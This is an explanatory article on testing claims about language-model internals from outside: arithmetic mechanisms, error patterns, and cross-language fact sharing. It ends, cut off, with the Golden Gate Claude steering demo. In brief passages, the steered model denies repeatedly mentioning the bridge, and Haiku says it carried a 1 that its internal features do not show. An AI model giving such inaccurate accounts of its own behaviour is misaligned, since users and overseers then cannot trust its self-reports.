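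The researchers identified these features by recording each one's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They also found the 6-plus-9 feature active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In one case, the model was predicting the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and it could get the year by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the 6-plus-9 feature with one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. Only the last digit changed, to match the last digit of 18, which is good evidence that the model sets the last digit separately from the rest of the number.

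Haiku used the same features when it gave a one-word answer to 36 + 59 in a chat, although its explanation afterwards was that it had carried the 1. An ordinary chat prompt can therefore trigger the mechanism, as long as the model answers immediately.

### Other ways to add

The obvious alternative is the method taught in schools, which adds one column at a time and carries. Some open models treat the columns separately. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes different groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits of an answer.

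Another possibility is that the model stores numbers as positions on circles, like the hands of a clock. On a circle with ten positions, 36 and 59 sit at 6 and 9. Moving nine positions on from 6 leads to 5, the last digit of the sum. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, together with a straight line along which numbers increase, in the open models GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. These models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the 10,000 two-digit sums right, respectively. Replacing a model's activity for a number with a reconstruction built only from the circles and the line preserved most of that activity's effect on the answer. The researchers could not isolate the step that turns the positions of the two numbers into the position of their sum.

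Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* traces this kind of addition to layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B. The model also uses that layer for dates. To find the month six months after August, it converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. The researchers changed the month by steering along the circles, but they had to enlarge the circles to many times their natural size, so they call their account incomplete.

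A model might also have no single method. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied individual neurons in four open models and concluded that the models add with a "bag of heuristics". One neuron might respond when the first number is even, and another might raise the probability of every answer between 150 and 180 when the result lies in that range. Each makes the right answer slightly more likely. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer were enough to explain most of the model's arithmetic, and 91% of these fitted a recognizable rule. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the sums it covered by an average of only 29 percentage points, from 95%, because other rules still favored the right answer.

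Both studies examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so researchers have described the same models as turning clock hands and as applying a bag of rules. Both descriptions could be right. For example, a neuron that responds to even numbers follows a simple rule, and may do so by using the circle with period 2. Haiku's two paths would also fit either description. The circle with period 10 gives the last digit, while the line and the circle with period 100 give the rough size.

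A model's behavior is unlikely to settle which description is best, but it can help with the narrower question of whether the model combines a rough estimate of the sum with an exact last digit or adds column by column and carries.

### Working out the mistakes

Suppose the last-digit path correctly gives 5 for 36 + 59, and the model chooses the number ending in 5 that is closest to its rough estimate. Any estimate between 90 and 100, such as 92, leads to the correct answer, 95. An estimate between 80 and 90 leads to 85, and one between 100 and 110 leads to 105.

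A column adder that forgets to carry the 1 also answers 85, because 3 + 5 is 8, so that answer doesn't distinguish the two accounts. The answer 105 does, because a column adder would have to carry 2 to get it, and two digits can never add up to 20.

Sums without a carry are even more useful. In 32 + 54 = 86, there is no carry to forget, yet a poor estimate can still lead to 76 or 96. A column adder might also reach 96 by carrying a 1 that doesn't exist, but no mistake with carrying leads to 76.

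A model could also reach 76 by misreading a digit, for example by reading 32 as 22. But a model that confuses digits at random should be off by 20 or 30 about as often as by 10, whereas a model that estimates poorly should be off by 10 much more often than by 20, and hardly ever by 30. The tester therefore needs to look at the whole distribution of errors.

None of this separates the two-path account from the circles, because a small slip on the circle with period 100 also produces an error of ten. Wrong last digits might separate them. If a model represents whether the answer is odd or even separately from the answer's position on the circle with period 5, it can lose one and keep the other. When the correct answer is 95, losing only the odd-or-even information leads to 90 or 100, while losing only the position on the circle leads to odd numbers such as 93 or 97. A memorized table that maps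 6 + 9 directly to "ends in 5" gives no reason to expect either pattern.

Questions about months offer another test. Sixteen months after August is December, since 8 + 16 = 24. If the model uses ordinary addition and is off by ten, it gets 14 or 34, which correspond to February and October, each two months from December. If it instead counts through the months, it is more likely to be off by one and answer November or January.

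The bag of heuristics is the hardest account to test this way. It predicts that a wrong answer will share several properties with the right one, such as its range or its last digit, but almost every near miss does. It also gives an outsider little help in predicting which sums the model will get wrong. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers from Llama 3 8B and found that more of the relevant neurons applied to the sums the model got wrong, but their combined contribution to the right answer was slightly weaker.

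### Errors close in digits and errors close in value

In one case, the pattern of a model's errors led researchers to a mechanism. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2025) gave 5,000 sums of seven numbers each to Llama 3 8B. Most of the wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100, such as 823 or 633 when the correct answer was 833. If the model handled each number as a single quantity with some noise, we would expect wrong answers closer to the right one, such as 831 or 834. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors affected only one digit of the answer.

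The model showed a similar pattern when comparing numbers. For pairs that differed in a single digit, it misidentified the larger number 6% of the time when the units digit differed, 3% when the tens digit differed and 8% when the hundreds digit differed. It was no better at comparing numbers hundreds apart than numbers a few units apart.

Levy and Geva suspected that the model stores each digit separately, so they trained probes on its internal activations to read each digit of a number as a position on a circle. In Llama 3 8B, the probes recovered every digit of 91% of numbers in base 10, compared with 67% in base 5 and at most 16% in the other small bases. A probe for the whole number succeeded less than 1% of the time. Mistral 7B gave similar results, although it splits numbers into single digits while Llama groups up to three digits into one token.

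Turning one digit's position halfway around its circle should change 375 to 325. In tests of this kind of change, the model gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases and came close in about half. An earlier steering method that treated numbers as points on a line succeeded less than 1% of the time. The digit code therefore affects the output, but the low success rate means the model may also use other codes.

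These errors are clearer evidence that the model represents digits separately than that it adds them by any particular method. In a sum of seven numbers, a wrong carry into the tens column also produces an error of 10, and one into the hundreds column produces an error of 100. Haiku's two paths could produce errors of 10 too, but they could not easily explain an excess of errors of exactly 100, because a very poor estimate should miss by 90 or 110 about as often as by 100. The comparisons of two numbers are useful because they involve no carrying.

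Levy and Geva also tested a closed model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. It was so accurate on shorter sums that they had to have it add 15 numbers at a time. Most of its wrong answers were again off by a multiple of 10.

Remainder problems can produce the opposite kind of error, in which the answer is close to the right number even if both its digits are wrong. In an informal experiment, a tester asked GPT-4.1 for 1025 modulo 57, the remainder when 1025 is divided by 57. The right answer is 56, the largest possible remainder, but the model gave 59 a probability of 53% and 58 a probability of 46%. For 1018 modulo 57, which is 49, it gave 52 about 60% and 53 about 40%. Both digits of 52 are wrong, but it is only three too high. The tester tried all 56 numbers from 970 to 1025, and the model's most probable answer was usually correct or off by at most three. GPT-4o behaved similarly.

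So GPT-4o can get the last digit right and the size wrong, or the size nearly right and the last digit wrong. We would expect both kinds of error from a model that computes the last digit and the size separately. But the tasks are very different, and the model may use unrelated mechanisms for them. The remainder experiment also shows why token probabilities are useful, because a single answer of "59" would not have revealed that 58 was almost as likely.

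### Carries that a model estimates

Carrying can involve a rough estimate, because a language model usually writes the leftmost digits first and has to anticipate any carry from digits it hasn't written yet. A person adding on paper starts from the right and so knows each carry before needing it.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied how the open model Qwen3-4B does this. They gave it 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers and defined a "carry potential", written Φ, for each digit of the answer. It is the total of the columns to the right, measured in units of the current column:

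Φ = (sum of the next column) / 10 + (sum of the column after that) / 100 + …

In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so Φ for the hundreds digit is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives the correct carry of 1.

Wen and colleagues proposed that the model estimates Φ with some random noise and then rounds the estimate down. It should make mistakes mainly when Φ is close to a whole number. If δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point, σ is the typical size of the noise, and Q(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds x, then

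probability of a wrong carry = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

This curve fitted the model's errors fairly well (R² = 0.80), with a noise level σ of about 0.05. At that level, the chance of a wrong carry is about 34% when Φ is 1.02, about 2% when it is 1.10, and practically zero when it is 1.51.

Evidence from inside the model supports this. When the researchers steered its activity toward a higher or lower carry, digits close to a threshold changed with a smaller push than digits far from one. They also trained probes to estimate the column sum and the carry from the model's activity, then recomputed each digit from those estimates. Replacing the estimated carry with the true one made 96.0% of digits right, while replacing only the estimated column sum made 90.5% right, so the carry is the weaker part of the calculation.

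Closed models make the same kind of mistake. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked several models to add two numbers of equal length and write only the answer. They used 100 random problems for each length from 1 to 100 digits, or 10,000 in all. Two kinds of error accounted for most of the wrong answers:

- In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted sideways. The researchers counted an answer if at least its first six digits matched such a shifted sum, which would happen by chance in about 0.002% of cases.
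- In a close carry error, the first wrong digit is one too high when the column to its right adds up to 9, or one too low when that column adds up to 10.

Together, these errors account for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Close carries were the most common kind for Opus, and misalignments for the other two.

Bie and colleagues found that close carries, which are carrying mistakes in columns that add up to 9 or 10, were far more frequent than any other carrying mistake. This counts against the idea that a model adds as people do on paper but sometimes fails to carry. Such a model would fail as often after 8 + 7 as after 5 + 5. Only about 19% of columns in random sums add up to 9 or 10, so random carrying mistakes would be close carries about a fifth of the time. The finding is what we would expect if the model estimates whether a carry is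 coming.

They also found that close carry errors occur largely independently of one another. If a model fails at each close carry with probability p, it correctly answers a sum containing n close carries with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 15, a typical number for 75-digit sums, and p = 2%, this probability is about 74%. The pattern fitted the open model Gemma 3 27B best. Several models did better than the formula predicts at the last close carry.

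Misaligned digits probably reveal more about how a model reads numbers than about how it adds them. Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o both appear to read digits in groups of three, and they most often shifted a number by three places. The Gemini models appear to read digits one at a time, and they most often shifted a number by one place. GPT-5, which reads digits in groups of three, was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three.

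### Which account fits two-digit sums

The table compares three explanations for errors of ten. If the model estimates the carry, these errors should occur mainly when the units digits add up to 9 or 10. If it omits the carry, they can occur whenever the units digits add up to 10 or more. If it estimates the whole sum poorly, the answer can be ten too high or too low, whatever the units digits are.

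| Sum | Wrong answer | Poor estimate of the whole sum | Forgotten carry | Estimated carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 + 59 = 95 | 85 | Possible | Possible | Unlikely |
| 36 + 59 = 95 | 105 | Possible | Impossible | Unlikely |
| 32 + 54 = 86 | 76 | Possible | Impossible | Impossible |
| 32 + 54 = 86 | 96 | Possible | Impossible | Unlikely |
| 34 + 55 = 89 | 99 | Possible | Impossible | Likely |
| 35 + 55 = 90 | 80 | Possible | Possible | Likely |

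"Likely" here means only more likely than for other sums. The formula from Wen and colleagues can't apply unchanged to numbers this short. For 35 + 55, Φ is exactly 1, so under the formula any noise would make the model drop the carry half the time, and even modest open models drop it much less often.

The results for long sums don't test Anthropic's claim directly. To write a 40-digit answer, a model has to produce many tokens and keep two long numbers aligned, which it doesn't need to do for 36 + 59. Haiku's rough path estimates the size of the whole answer, whereas models adding long numbers seem to estimate the carry from the lower digits. The resemblance makes it more plausible that language models combine exact digits with approximate sizes, but a model could do either without the other.

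Written reasoning would make the test even less informative about how the model adds internally. A model that writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" follows the school method in its text, however it computes 6 + 9 internally. If it then answers 85, it may have failed to add the carry it wrote down. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro can reason before they answer, so some of their errors on long sums may come from similar steps in hidden reasoning.

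### Multiplication and unfamiliar symbols

Errors in multiplication also show signs of the circles. In *Close enough?* (October 2026), Bolton, Tilaye and Day gave small open models 16,991 multiplication problems, from one-digit numbers up to three-digit by four-digit numbers. Qwen3.5-2B got 3,542 tens digits wrong. In 92.7% of these cases, the wrong digit had the same parity (odd or even) as the right one. Random wrong digits would match 4 times out of 9, or 44.4% of the time. The model seems to have kept parity more reliably than the digit itself, as it might if it stored parity on a separate circle.

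The carry formula did not extend to products of two-digit numbers, where it fitted the errors worse than a flat line. In the two highest columns, however, 64% and 85% of the wrong digits were off by one, so mistakes with carries may cause most of the errors there. The wrong products differed from the right ones by only 1.1% on average.

Two other Qwen models showed a weaker odd-even effect, at 69.5% and 67.9%, while Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 E2B were at chance level. Those last two may still have the circles. Goodfire reports a circle with period 2 in Llama 3.1 8B, a larger relative of the Llama model tested here. Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 E2B also got fewer than 30% of the products right, and Bolton and colleagues suggest that they may have been close to guessing on the harder ones. Nobody has yet looked inside the Qwen models to confirm the explanation.

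In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models know the rules of addition. When they replaced each digit with an arbitrary symbol, such as Y for 7, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99.81% to 7.51%, and GPT-4o's from 93.39% to 9.59%. Yan and colleagues conclude that the models match familiar patterns instead of applying rules.

This result does little to show which account of how Haiku adds is right. A table of last digits, a set of circles and a column method all require the model to recognize the digits first. A model that uses any of them would have to translate the symbols, and could fail at that step even if its method of adding still worked. Models that had learned to reason at length did better. On a measure of whether a model added the columns correctly, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.1% with symbols, while a version trained on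 the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model scored 40%. The fall in accuracy is evidence against a mechanism that works equally well with any notation, but Anthropic never claimed that Haiku has one.

Yan and colleagues also swapped the order of the numbers. Some small open models got A + B right but B + A wrong in up to about 20% of 50,000 pairs. This suggests a more specific test for a model with two paths. Haiku's feature for 6 plus 9 responds to the two digits in either order, so swapping 36 and 59 should leave the last digit correct. If the swap changes the answer, the new one should usually be off by a multiple of ten.

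Yan and colleagues treat uneven accuracy as further evidence of pattern matching. Many of the models got worse at four to six digits and then improved again at eight to ten. But GPT-5's accuracy rises and falls with how a number is split into tokens, so tokenization can also produce an uneven curve.

### Getting enough errors

The best test of Anthropic's claim would use two-digit sums, but current models make very few mistakes on them. If a closed model got 99.9% of the 10,000 possible sums right, the tester would have only ten errors to study. The most informative sums are those with no carry from the units column. They make up only 55% of the total, so they would probably account for five or six of the errors. Even if all of those were errors of ten, the tester could hardly tell whether answers ten too low were as common as answers ten too high.

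Asking again would help only a little, because wrong answers would still be rare. Longer sums produce more errors, but the model may add them differently. Three-digit sums with answers below 1,000 are a reasonable compromise for models that read three digits as one token, because they can still write the whole answer in one step.

Where a service still reports token probabilities, they would solve most of the problem, because every correct answer would also provide evidence. For 32 + 54, the tester could compare the probability of the wrong answer 76 with those of 75, 77 and 66, and repeat this for all 5,500 sums without a carry. If the model combines a rough size with an exact last digit, 76 should be more likely than 75 or 77, and much more likely than 66. If the model adds by columns and only its carries are unreliable, 76 should not stand out. If answers like 76 are often too unlikely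 for the service to list, the tester can still count how often they are listed across the sums, compared with their neighbors.

Researchers can learn what to expect by running the test on open models whose internals have already been studied. At the accuracies that Kantamneni and Tegmark report, Llama 3.1 8B makes about 200 mistakes on the 10,000 sums and GPT-J makes nearly 2,000. If these models also favor 76 over 75 and 77, the same result from a Claude model would fit both the circles and Haiku's two paths, but it would still count against column addition with unreliable carries.

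## Whether a model that shares concepts across languages answers alike in each

Claude 3.5 Haiku reuses features across languages, for example when it finds the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. According to Anthropic, this overlap suggests that Claude can learn something in one language and use it in another.

An outsider can test whether a model shares concepts across languages by asking it the same questions in several of them. The results are hard to interpret because the answers can match without any internal sharing and can differ even when the model shares a great deal.

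### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues divide the task into an operation (finding an opposite), an operand (smallness) and the language of the answer. Of the 27 features they grouped as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 had enough influence to appear in all three pruned attribution graphs. A feature can be active on the French prompt and have little influence on the French answer, so the second count is a better measure of how much of the mechanism producing the answers is shared across languages.

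The steering experiments are stronger evidence. The researchers replaced the antonym features in each language's prompt with synonym features from an English prompt. Haiku then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the original prompt. The injected features needed about four times their usual activity to change the answer, and this threshold was similar in all three languages. Heat features from an English prompt likewise made the model give the opposite of "hot" in the right language. Swapping the features that track the language changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

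The shared features for largeness still have stronger direct links to "large" and "big" than to the French or Chinese words, which depend more on language-specific features. Lindsey and colleagues describe the representation as multilingual, with English as the default output.

To see whether the sharing goes beyond one question, they measured feature overlap between paragraphs on many topics and translations of those paragraphs. For each layer and pair of languages, they computed the intersection over union:

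overlap = features active in both versions ÷ features active in at least one version

If an English paragraph activates 100 features and its French translation activates 80, with 60 in common, the overlap is 60 / (100 + 80 − 60), or 50%. Unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages served as a baseline. Overlap was highest in the middle layers. Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of features across languages that a smaller model did. The increase was especially clear for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, pairs with no common alphabet.

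This measure counts a feature if it is active anywhere in the paragraph. It shows that Haiku represents a text and its translation similarly while reading them, but not that Haiku uses the shared features to recall facts.

### From shared concepts to shared facts

An outsider would learn almost nothing from matching answers to the original question. French text alone can teach a model that "grand" is the opposite of "petit", so a model with separate French and English mechanisms would give matching answers too. A better test would use something the model could have learned in only one language. Sharing concepts across languages may seem to imply that a fact the model knows in German is also available in Korean.

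That prediction needs more than the claim provides. To answer in Korean from a fact it learned in German, a model has to succeed at three steps:

1. Recognition: the Korean question activates the same concepts as the German one.
2. Retrieval: those concepts lead to the fact.
3. Expression: the model puts the answer into Korean.

Anthropic's experiment used common adjectives, which appear often in the training text of all three languages. An obscure actor's name in Korean script might not activate the same feature as the German spelling. Even if it did, the link from the actor to the fact could depend partly on German-language features. If answering takes three steps, and each succeeds 85% of the time independently of the others, the model will answer about 61% (0.85³) of the Korean questions whose answers it knows in German.

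A wrong answer in Korean is weak evidence against shared concepts, while a right answer is better evidence for them if the model did not learn the fact from Korean text.

### Tests with facts from one language

Translated exams do not meet this condition because a model may have learned the same general knowledge separately in each language, as Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models*. They instead used multiple-choice questions with the question and its answer options in different languages, which forces the model to connect the languages. They attribute failures to a "crosslingual knowledge barrier". However, such questions are unlike ordinary text, and the mixture could cause a model to answer wrongly even if it stores the fact in a shared form.

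*ECLEKTIC* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) instead selects existing facts, drawing its 384 questions from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages in July 2023. An example question is who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films. The answer, Tobias Meister, is well known on the German-language internet but has little presence elsewhere. Human annotators checked the questions and their translations into the other 11 languages.

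A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from the same month as Claude 3.5 Haiku was right in both the original and the second language 34.4% of the time. Its transfer score, which is how often it was right in the second language when it was right in the original, was 60.8%. GPT-4o scored 67.0% and Gemini 2.0 Pro 65.0%. Sharing an alphabet made a large difference. Gemini's transfer score was 23.5% from Portuguese to Japanese and 100% from German to Indonesian, which are unrelated but both use Latin letters.

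Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, object that the transfer score also reflects how reliably a model recalls facts in any language. Suppose a model answers each question correctly 60% of the time, whatever the language. If a tester asks each question once in each of two languages, the model will be right in the second for only about 60% of the questions it got right in the first, even though language makes no difference to its accuracy. For example, the larger of OpenAI's two open GPT-OSS models had a transfer score of 61 and the smaller 53.5, but only because the larger recalled more facts in the original language.

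Bajpai and colleagues therefore asked each question ten times per language. They fitted a straight line relating a model's success rate in other languages to its rate in the original one, and used the slope as an adjusted score. With a score of 75, a question that the model gets right eight times out of ten in the original language should come out right about six times in the others. Their results from June 2026 include three Claude models:

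| Model | Accuracy in other languages | Drop from the original language | Adjusted transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.5% | 8.0 points | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.2% | 10.3 points | 73.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.1% | 8.7 points | 74.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.8% | 8.4 points | 59.8 |

Haiku 4.5 has about the same drop as Gemini 3 Flash but a much lower adjusted score, because it knows far fewer of the facts to begin with. The adjusted scores have wide margins of error, so the small difference between Opus and Sonnet means little. The models ran at default reasoning settings. Bajpai and colleagues found that reasoning improves transfer in Gemini models, and the models may use some of that reasoning to link the languages. A tester interested in internal sharing should turn reasoning off.

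Newer models showed no clear progress in transferring these facts, but their median adjusted score on mathematics word problems was 0.97, up from 0.90 for older models. On exam questions that require reasoning, it rose from 0.75 to 0.93. A shared script helped only with the Wikipedia facts. The gap on obscure facts does little to contradict Anthropic's finding, because naming the opposite of "small" is arguably closer to reasoning with common concepts than to recalling a German voice actor. The near-equal scores on mathematics don't confirm the finding either, since a model could have learned arithmetic separately in each language.

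In *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025) used a larger benchmark, asking 14 open models about 800 questions in each of 13 languages. Every correct answer was a country. Llama 3 70B was wrong 2.4% of the time when the question was in the language associated with that country and 9.9% of the time otherwise. They conclude that models store facts in separate language silos. But a model that doesn't recognize a name might guess a country where people speak the language of the question. That guess would always be right when the language matches the country and always wrong when it doesn't, so guessing alone could produce a gap.

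### Wrong answers that cluster around the right one

A model's wrong answers can help show whether it has lost access to a fact. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly states in Hindi that Kreeda Bharti, an Indian organization, dates from 1992, but in Hebrew it often gives the wrong year. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) reasoned that if the fact were unavailable in Hebrew, the model's guesses could fall almost anywhere. They found the guesses clustered around 1992.

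Piratla and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each question ten times per language. To compare free-text answers, they converted each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then averaged the lists for each question in each language. For about 90% of the ECLeKTic questions, the averages for the original and other languages were about as close to each other as the averages for correct answers were. Models also agreed across languages more often when their answers in the original language were consistent. The researchers conclude that most of the gap comes from lower confidence in the second language rather than missing knowledge.

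Some of the clustering could come from guessing. The name Kreeda Bharti suggests a modern Indian organization, so a model that had never learned the date might still guess a recent year in any language, and those guesses could average close to 1992. Answers to questions about people's names are harder to guess this way, so those questions provide better evidence.

One wrong answer in Hebrew is weak evidence that the model lacks the fact in that language. The tester should ask repeatedly and look at the most common answer. Setting the temperature to zero is a poor substitute, and some services no longer allow it. On the Kreeda Bharti question, Gemini answered 1986 every time at temperature zero, but its answers at the default temperature averaged 1991.7.

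### Agreement without sharing

Experiments on open models show that a model can give the same answer in two languages without relying on the same stored fact. In *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024) changed a model's weights so that it gave a false answer in one language, such as a wrong birthplace for Alan Turing, then asked the same question in other languages. The false answer should also appear in another language if the model uses one stored fact for both, but not if it stores a separate copy for each.

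They ran this test on models with 7 billion parameters, editing 500 known facts per language. When the multilingual model BLOOM knew a fact in one language, it also knew the fact in a language with a different script 36% of the time on average. Only 8.4% of the edits carried over between such languages. Across the models, agreement was higher between Cyrillic and Latin-script languages than among the Cyrillic languages, but edits carried over better among the Cyrillic languages. A tester who judged sharing by agreement would have ranked these groups in the wrong order.

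The 8.4% may be too low, because editing may change how a model responds to certain wordings without changing everything it has stored about the fact. Controlling the training data is a more direct approach. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, took a small English model, trained it further on Persian text, and tested it in Persian on 500 facts, each with one correct answer and four similar wrong ones.

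| Persian training text | Accuracy in Persian |
|---|---|
| None | 26.0% |
| All of it | 46.6% |
| Without sentences that mention both subject and answer | 40.0% |
| Without any sentence that mentions the subject | 32.4% |
| Without a similar amount of unrelated text | 47.2% |

Persian training raised accuracy by 20.6 points, but by only 6.4 points when it included no Persian text about the subjects. By this rough measure, less than a third of the improvement could have come from knowledge learned in English, and the rest depended on that Persian text. Much of the model's agreement between English and Persian therefore came from learning the same facts separately in each language.

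In the third row, the model still did fairly well after the researchers removed every sentence that stated the fact directly, probably because it picked up associations from neighboring sentences. The same problem could affect ECLeKTic, because a fact without a Korean Wikipedia article may still have left traces in other Korean text. A correct Korean answer is therefore weaker evidence that the model shares knowledge across languages than it seems.

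Oji and colleagues used models with only 572 million parameters, and larger ones may transfer more. Transfer also depended on how often the subject appeared in the English text. It was close to the 26% floor for subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions and reached 46% to 51% for those with 100,000 to 10 million. However, Goldman and colleagues got similar transfer scores from large closed models on ECLeKTic's obscure topics and on a second set of questions based on popular articles, so the obscure topics may not understate what large models share.

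### Sharing without agreement

A model can also reach the right answer in a form shared across languages and still give a wrong reply. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) studied this in Llama 2 7B and the small BLOOM-560M. They used the logit lens, which applies a model's output step to an earlier layer to show which words score highest there. When they asked Llama 2 in Chinese for the capital of Canada, the English word "Ottawa" scored highest in the middle layers, but the model answered "Toronto" in Chinese.

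The same pattern held on average for questions that the models answered correctly in English but wrongly in another language. The correct answer rose in rank in the middle layers, and the wrong one overtook it only near the final layer.

If the last layers cause such errors, bypassing them should help. Wang and colleagues replaced them with a linear formula for each language, fitted to correct answers. Accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% in Llama 2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM. This is good evidence that expression sometimes fails, but the replacement removed only about 15% of the errors, so most may have other causes.

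In larger closed models, recognition seems to be the greater problem. Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the relevant Wikipedia text in its original language along with each translated question. The share of questions it got right in both languages rose from 34.5% to 94.3%, so it could nearly always express an answer in the second language once it had the text. Piratla and colleagues instead left the names in translated questions in their original spelling, which recovered 60% to 70% of the drop in accuracy for Gemini 2.0 models. Since this changed only the names, many of the facts must have been available in the second language.

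Models may not always share more across languages as they grow. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (Lim, Aji and Cohn, 2025) applied the logit lens to Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models. In the middle layers, the smaller models' activity was closer to the English answers, while the larger models' activity moved toward the language of the question. This may not conflict with Anthropic's finding that Haiku shares more than a smaller model, because the logit lens measures whether activity resembles the words of a particular language, such as English or Korean. Two languages could share a feature for largeness that resembles neither language's words.

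### Why sharing can differ from fact to fact

In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) studied how training leads to shared or separate representations. They trained tiny models, typically with about 2 million parameters, on the births and deaths of invented people, described in two invented languages. Early in training, the models began to represent the same fact either alike in both languages or differently in each.

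The model kept the languages separate when the language of a sentence was easy to recognize and helped to predict the answer. Spanish texts, for example, mention Spanish cities more often than English texts do, so a model can improve its early predictions by using the language as a clue. Stating more of the facts in both languages made the model more likely to unify them. Making the languages harder to tell apart had the same effect, which may explain why transfer is easier between languages with the same alphabet.

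One model could share some kinds of fact across languages and keep others separate. Even when no fact appeared in both languages, models could recall up to 99% of birth years across languages, but only about 9% of birth cities. There were 20 possible years and 100 possible cities. A finding about the concept "small" is therefore a poor guide to how a model stores birthplaces.

In the tiny models, the similarity of the internal representations predicted recall across languages almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.97. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, a similar measure predicted success on ECLeKTic only moderately, scoring about 0.65 compared with 0.5 for guessing. If full access to a real language model's activity allows no better prediction than this, a tester can't expect to infer the amount of sharing from accuracy alone.

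### Looking for the same unusual mistake

Unusual mistakes make a better test here too. If a model wrongly says in Hebrew that an Israeli singer was born in Haifa, and says the same in Korean, a single stored error explains this better than two separate ones.

Lim and colleagues measured something similar with translated multiple-choice exam questions, which Qwen 2.5 3B answered correctly 47.8% of the time. When it was wrong in one language, it chose the same wrong option in another 44% of the time on average. With four options and random errors, we would expect about 17% (0.522 / 3). The excess could reflect shared knowledge, but a plausible wrong option might also cause the same error separately in each language. Open questions reduce this problem because they don't list any answers.

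A tester could start with questions to which the model gives the same wrong answer nearly every time in the original language, then ask them in a language with a different script. Three controls would help:

- Shuffle the wrong answers among questions of the same type and count the matches again, as in the test with towns and states.
- Ask other companies' models too, and drop any mistake that they also make. People in many countries take Toronto for the capital of Canada, so a model could learn that error from text in several languages.
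- Check for clues in the question. A Georgian surname might lead a model to guess Tbilisi in any language.

Suppose the tester has 100 such mistakes and decides in advance that at least 20 matches beyond the shuffled count will count as a pass. The tester estimates the chance of a pass at 70% if the two languages share stored facts of this kind and 5% if they don't. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 14 and raises the tester's confidence in sharing from 0.60 to 0.95. A failure lowers it only to 0.32, because recognition or expression could have failed in the second language.

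A model could make the same mistakes in two languages either because the languages share a concept or because it translates everything into English internally. Words whose English translation has two meanings could help tell these apart. The French word "léger" means light in weight, and its opposite is "lourd" (heavy). If the model is asked for the opposite of "léger", the answer "sombre" (dark) would make sense only if it had gone through the English word "light". A capable model will almost never answer "sombre", but where a service reports token probabilities, the tester can check whether that answer is more likely for "léger" than for an adjective such as "rapide" (fast), whose English translation doesn't have this double meaning.

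## What the public could learn from a steered model

Outsiders can normally use a closed model only as its developer built it. But for 24 hours in May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to Golden Gate Claude on its website. This was a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic had altered internally by amplifying a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge.

### What users saw

The model brought the bridge into almost everything. According to Anthropic, it would advise someone with $10 to spend it on driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and it would write love stories about a car that longed to cross on a foggy day. In *Golden Gate Claude*, Willison asked it to name a pet pelican, and its first suggestion was "Golden Gate", to suit the bird's "striking orange color and beautiful suspension cables". Its recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels included wiping away any fog and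 pouring the chocolate over the "bridge/brick combination".

*golden gate claude, round 1* (riceissa, 2024) records a longer conversation. The user asked why the model kept mentioning the bridge, and the model denied doing so. The user then proposed a game in which the model could not mention San Francisco or the bridge for ten replies. When the user asked how it was doing, it described the morning fog and the wind in the Bay Area. When asked where it was, it said it couldn't answer because that "would involve discussing the iconic bridge". The model gave up after several more failures.

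*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes the research behind the demo. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break the model's activity down into a few features from a dictionary of up to 34 million. When they held the bridge feature at ten times its highest value on ordinary text, the model began to claim that it was the bridge. The public version still called itself Claude in riceissa's conversation, so it may have run at a lower strength. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the strength used.

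### What the demo supported

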